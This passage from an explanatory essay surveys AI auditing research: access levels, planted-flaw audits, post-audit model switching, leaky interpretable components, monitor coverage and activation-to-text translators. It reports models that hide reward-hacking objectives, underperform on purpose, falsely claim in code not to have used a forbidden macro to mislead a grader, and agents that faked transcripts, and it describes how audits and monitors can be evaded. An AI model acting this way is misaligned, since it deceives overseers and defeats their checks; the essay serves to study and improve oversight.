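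Two of the apartments were included to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms of an invented apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom. A sensible person should have lowered that price.

| Task | Result in the first experiment |
|---|---|
| Guess what the model will predict | People who saw the weights of the two-feature model did best |
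| Follow the model on ordinary apartments | No significant difference between that group and people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights |
| Correct the price of the three-bathroom apartment | People who saw the weights corrected it less |

People can therefore understand a model better and still be worse at catching its mistakes. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave the same result. In both experiments, people who had a model's help estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than people who didn't, but they would have done even better by copying its prediction.

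The other two experiments suggest why showing people the weights did harm. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw a model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had before. In the fourth, some participants read a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people busy with the weights overlook the unusual number of bathrooms. If so, an organisation can fix the problem easily. The heating-pad manufacturer, for instance, could have reviewers read the booklet and list any missing warnings before they see the model's verdict.

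The participants were laypeople who earned a few dollars, and a professional valuer might notice a third bathroom whatever else was on the screen. The finding is also about legible calculations, and legible answers may have a different effect. In OpenAI's experiment with provers and verifiers, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately as the solutions became easier to check. But Bell and colleagues' participants understood readable models no better than opaque ones, so a developer can't assume that readability raises the share of errors people catch. If reviewers in the earlier calculation had caught 25% of the legible system's errors instead of 70%, errors would have gone uncaught in 2.25% of cases, compared with 1.4% for the opaque system.

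### What querying from outside can miss

An auditor's results also depend on what the company lets them examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for any input the auditor chooses |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities of possible next words |
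| White-box | The parameters, the model's internal activity and the ability to train it further |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results |

Outside audits of the leading models had mostly relied on black-box access, which Casper and colleagues consider too weak. The main difficulty is the number of possible inputs. Suppose someone has tampered with the heating-pad checker so that it returns "met" for any booklet containing one particular ten-digit serial number. An auditor who tried a million random serial numbers would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. An auditor with the training data might notice that number beside a suspicious run of "met" verdicts.

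Auditors also can't separate a model from the filters around it using queries alone, so a dangerous model may look safe because a filter blocks its worst answers. A developer who knows the tests can pass them by correcting only the answers they cover. A failed test doesn't reveal the cause, so the developer may train the model on the failed examples and leave the underlying fault in place.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to the input would alter the output, and use this to search step by step for an input that makes the model fail. The auditor can also train the model a little further, which sometimes revives dangerous abilities that the developer had suppressed. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tell conservative and liberal users what each wants to hear. A black-box auditor can only compare the chatbot's answers. If a white-box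 auditor couldn't identify users' politics from the model's internal activity, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt to them, though not proof, because a better method might still find the information.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk of leaks and show how the system behaves in use. Random sampling can also put an upper bound on the average error rate, as with the 299 "met" verdicts that an expert rechecked, if later cases resemble the sample. It can't rule out a rare trigger. Querying should therefore be part of every audit, but people disagree about when an auditor needs more than that.

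Companies worry that giving auditors wider access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses on the company's servers without copying the parameters, or work in secure rooms under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. These arrangements cost money but don't limit the model's capabilities.

### Tests with planted flaws

Researchers can measure what auditors miss by planting a flaw and asking people who don't know about it to investigate. *AuditBench* (2026) describes two such exercises from 2025. In one, by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a language model with a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that rewarded it. Three teams found the objective, but the only team limited to querying the model did not. This suggests that limited access hinders auditors, though the unsuccessful team could also have been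 unlucky or less skilled. In the other exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, models deliberately did badly on tests, and auditors could not identify them with black-box access alone.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tests models trained to covertly favour one party under a certain condition. Auditors received more information at each of four levels. At the first three, all five black-box testing methods failed on every trained model, even though auditors at the third level knew what triggered the behaviour. Automated audits with a tool called Petri also failed at these levels. Detection rose modestly at the fourth level, where auditors knew whom the model favoured, but a real auditor would seldom know this.

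Each combination of method, model and level had only 30 attempts. A method that worked 10% of the time would fail all 30 about 4% of the time, so zero successes in one combination is weak evidence, but the same result in every combination is unlikely to be due to chance.

Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. A model that reveals its flaw when asked is too easy a test, so *AuditBench* uses models that resist direct questions. Some planted secrets are also very simple, such as the single word that one model in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) hints at but never writes. A real fault could be harder to recognise because nobody has defined it in advance.

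Human teams also can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so researchers increasingly use AI auditors, which need supervision themselves. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had to look for planted flaws in medical models by submitting data and reading the predictions. The researchers hid each flaw inside the tool that returned the predictions and disabled every other tool. They also recorded each call, used a program to flag any that tried to look inside the tool instead of querying the model, and read the flagged calls one by one. Without such checks, an AI auditor could seem to have found a flaw by querying the model when it had only read the answer inside the tool.

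### Owners who change the model after the audit

The model stayed the same throughout those exercises, but a company can change its model after an audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) analyses this possibility as a three-stage game.

1. The company tells the auditor what type of model it uses, such as decision trees, but not which one.
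2. The auditor submits cases and receives the model's real answers.
3. The company may then switch to any other model of that type that gives the same answers to those cases. It can't change those answers, because the auditor could submit the cases again and notice.

Suppose the auditor of a lender wants to know

gap = share of group A approved − share of group B approved.

Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. The auditor submits 100 from each, and the lender approves 50 from each, so the measured gap in approval rates is zero. If the lender's type of model can produce any pattern of answers, the lender can switch to a model that gives the same answers for the audited applicants but approves all 900 remaining members of A and none of the remaining members of B. The overall approval rates are then 95% and 5%, a gap of 90 points.

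A simple model leaves much less room for this. If the lender approves everyone whose credit score is above some cut-off between 1 and 100, the auditor can find the cut-off with seven queries, each chosen to halve the remaining possibilities. Any other cut-off would then contradict one of the lender's earlier answers.

Godinot and colleagues prove that if a type of model can fit any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing test cases gives a better guarantee than choosing them at random, because one answer gives no information about the others. They prove a similar result for models that can fit any pattern with a limited number of errors. In experiments on common models for tabular data, types with higher capacity, measured by how well they can fit random labels, left more room for manipulation.

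This gives developers a reason to restrict their models even if no one reads them. But a model can have high capacity without being opaque. A decision tree with millions of branches can fit almost anything, and each of its steps is easy to follow.

Even so, the random sample correctly measures the gap on the day of the audit. If the auditor returned without warning and submitted ten new applicants from each group, the lender's switch would be obvious. The lender could also commit to its parameters before the audit and later prove that the same parameters produced each decision, which would rule out the third stage for a model of any capacity. The danger is greatest when a company needs to pass only one audit and doesn't have to prove what it runs afterwards.

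Real audits have met similar obstacles. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) reports that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation. In other cases, researchers received promised data late, with errors or not at all. An unannounced change can spoil a study whatever the reason for it, though these cases don't show that anyone meant to deceive the researchers.

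A company can also influence an audit before it begins. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this and assumes that companies avoid outright forgery because they fear the penalties.

| Manipulation | With queries only | With training data and code |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the parameters after training | Auditors miss it | Auditors can find it |
| Train many models and present the one that suits the company | Auditors miss it | Auditors still miss it, unless the company registered its plans in advance |

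The second kind takes advantage of the Rashomon effect. A company can search many equally accurate models for one that happens to pass the audit, just as a developer can search them for a readable one. Retraining with the same code and data would reproduce the model and reveal nothing wrong, so an auditor needs to know how many other models the company tried.

### Readable parts that carry extra information

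Making one part of a model readable can also leave important information elsewhere in the model. A concept bottleneck model first scores a few concepts that people have named, then calculates its answer from those scores alone. For the heating pad's booklet, the concepts might be "warns about burns" and "gives a time limit". An auditor would expect each score to reflect only whether the booklet fits that description.

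Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that the scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are meant to measure. Suppose booklets from one printer score 0.91 for "warns about burns" and booklets from another score 0.93. A reader would take both scores as "yes", but the second stage of the model can use the difference to identify the printer and pass or fail the booklet accordingly. The developer could prevent this by rounding every score to 0 or 1, but that might make the model less accurate.

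Anthropic found a related problem in a 2022 study of SoLU, a component meant to make each neuron in a language model respond to one recognisable thing. SoLU raised the share of neurons that people could interpret from about 35% to about 60%, and the model performed about as well as before. But the researchers also found signs that SoLU had made other features harder to see, because the network could pass them along as very small signals that a later step amplified. An auditor who only counted interpretable neurons would have missed this problem.

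In both studies, information moved out of view, which shows how displacement could happen inside a model. Neither study measured whether this left anyone worse off.

For current language models, the bigger concern is reasoning they don't write out. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Nobody has shown that monitoring caused this, and a more capable model might well develop the ability anyway. Either way, an auditor who reads only the text sees a smaller share of the model's reasoning.

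### Systems outside the audit's scope

An auditor who examines a model thoroughly may still learn little about the product, because the product's other parts can change the outcome while the model stays the same.

| Part | What could go wrong with the heating-pad checker |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Someone adds a line telling the model to accept partial warnings |
| Retrieval | The search step misses the page about diabetes, so the model never receives it |
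| Tools | The model gains permission to edit the risk file as well as read it |
| Internal versions | Engineers start using a newer model that no auditor has examined |

The last row describes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The main model was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That system wasn't running at the time. The claim is plausible, but it is OpenAI's estimate of how well its own system would have worked.

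The investigation had gaps too. METR found that agents had successfully faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out that it had missed better fakes. It also couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers. Even with good logs, an auditor can't rerun a model that the company doesn't make available.

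This was a gap in coverage, not evidence that audits of released models had shifted risk to unreleased ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that such a shift could happen if a company moved its safety staff to the models outsiders would examine.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, want outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and test specific claims about their monitors. The first is that monitors cover every internal use of the company's models. Others are that the monitors would detect an agent operating without permission, and that the monitors can themselves be trusted, which is a real question because companies often build them from their own internal models. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a pilot with OpenAI and would gain work if the idea spread. Anthropic also plans to take in evaluators from several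 organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

These evaluators could discover that a monitor is switched off, which testing the released model could not reveal. But they would depend on the company to tell them about every internal system, so the claim about coverage is probably the hardest to verify.

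### Translating a model's activity into text

Auditors who have access to a model's internals still need a way to understand them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that developers can apply to an existing model without redesigning it. As a model processes each token, its internal state is a long list of numbers. One copy of the model learns to describe that list in words, and a second, shortened copy learns to recover the numbers from the description. The researchers train the pair to make the recovered list as close as possible to the original, and measure success as

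share explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average list),

where both errors are average squared differences. The translators they tested reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between 20% and 40% of the variation is missing from the reconstruction. Something an auditor wants to know could be in the missing part.

This training doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true or even readable. As with the concept scores, the two copies could develop a private code within ordinary-looking text. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes would have destroyed most codes, but they made the reconstruction only slightly worse. The descriptions therefore seem to convey information mainly through their ordinary meaning.

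The method has helped find real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The method's translations kept referring to Russian long before the answer began, as if the user's first language were Russian. These references led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The example is convincing because the researchers could confirm the explanation in the training data.

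Translations can also reveal reasoning that a model doesn't write down. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to do a task without macros, which are stored shortcuts for a series of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. According to the translation, the model was thinking about a grader and saw the line as a way to mislead it, but it wrote none of this down. In another test, Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and declined. It never questioned the scenario in its written reasoning, but the translation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A company that read only the written reasoning would have treated the refusal as stronger evidence of safety than it was.

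Researchers can't observe what a model believes, so they checked these signs of suspicion indirectly. The translations mentioned testing more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made a test more realistic. They flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the translator to AI agents and had them investigate the model from Marks and colleagues' exercise. These agents found the root cause of its misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data. That would help an auditor whose client refuses to share the data, but the auditor would still need the model's parameters and enough computing power to train nearly two more copies of it.

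The translations also contain many false details. Given a text about a Korean dynasty, for example, a translation may name a historical source that the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but can't check claims about the model's internal processing that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use translations to form hypotheses, which they then test by other methods.

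By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had made such work a priority. Lindsey explains that the team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of neural networks, which has proved difficult. It now concentrates on research likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Smith and colleagues announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already bases monitors for models in public use on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, because many of the techniques are new and people don't yet understand their limits well.

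Even a fairly accurate monitor would work poorly as the only defence because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company handles ten million conversations a day, and 100 of them involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 80 real cases along with about 100,000 false alarms. Reviewers would have to read about 1,250 flagged conversations for each real case. A second, more expensive check on the flagged conversations could reduce the false alarms, but it wouldn't find the 20 real cases that the first monitor missed each day.
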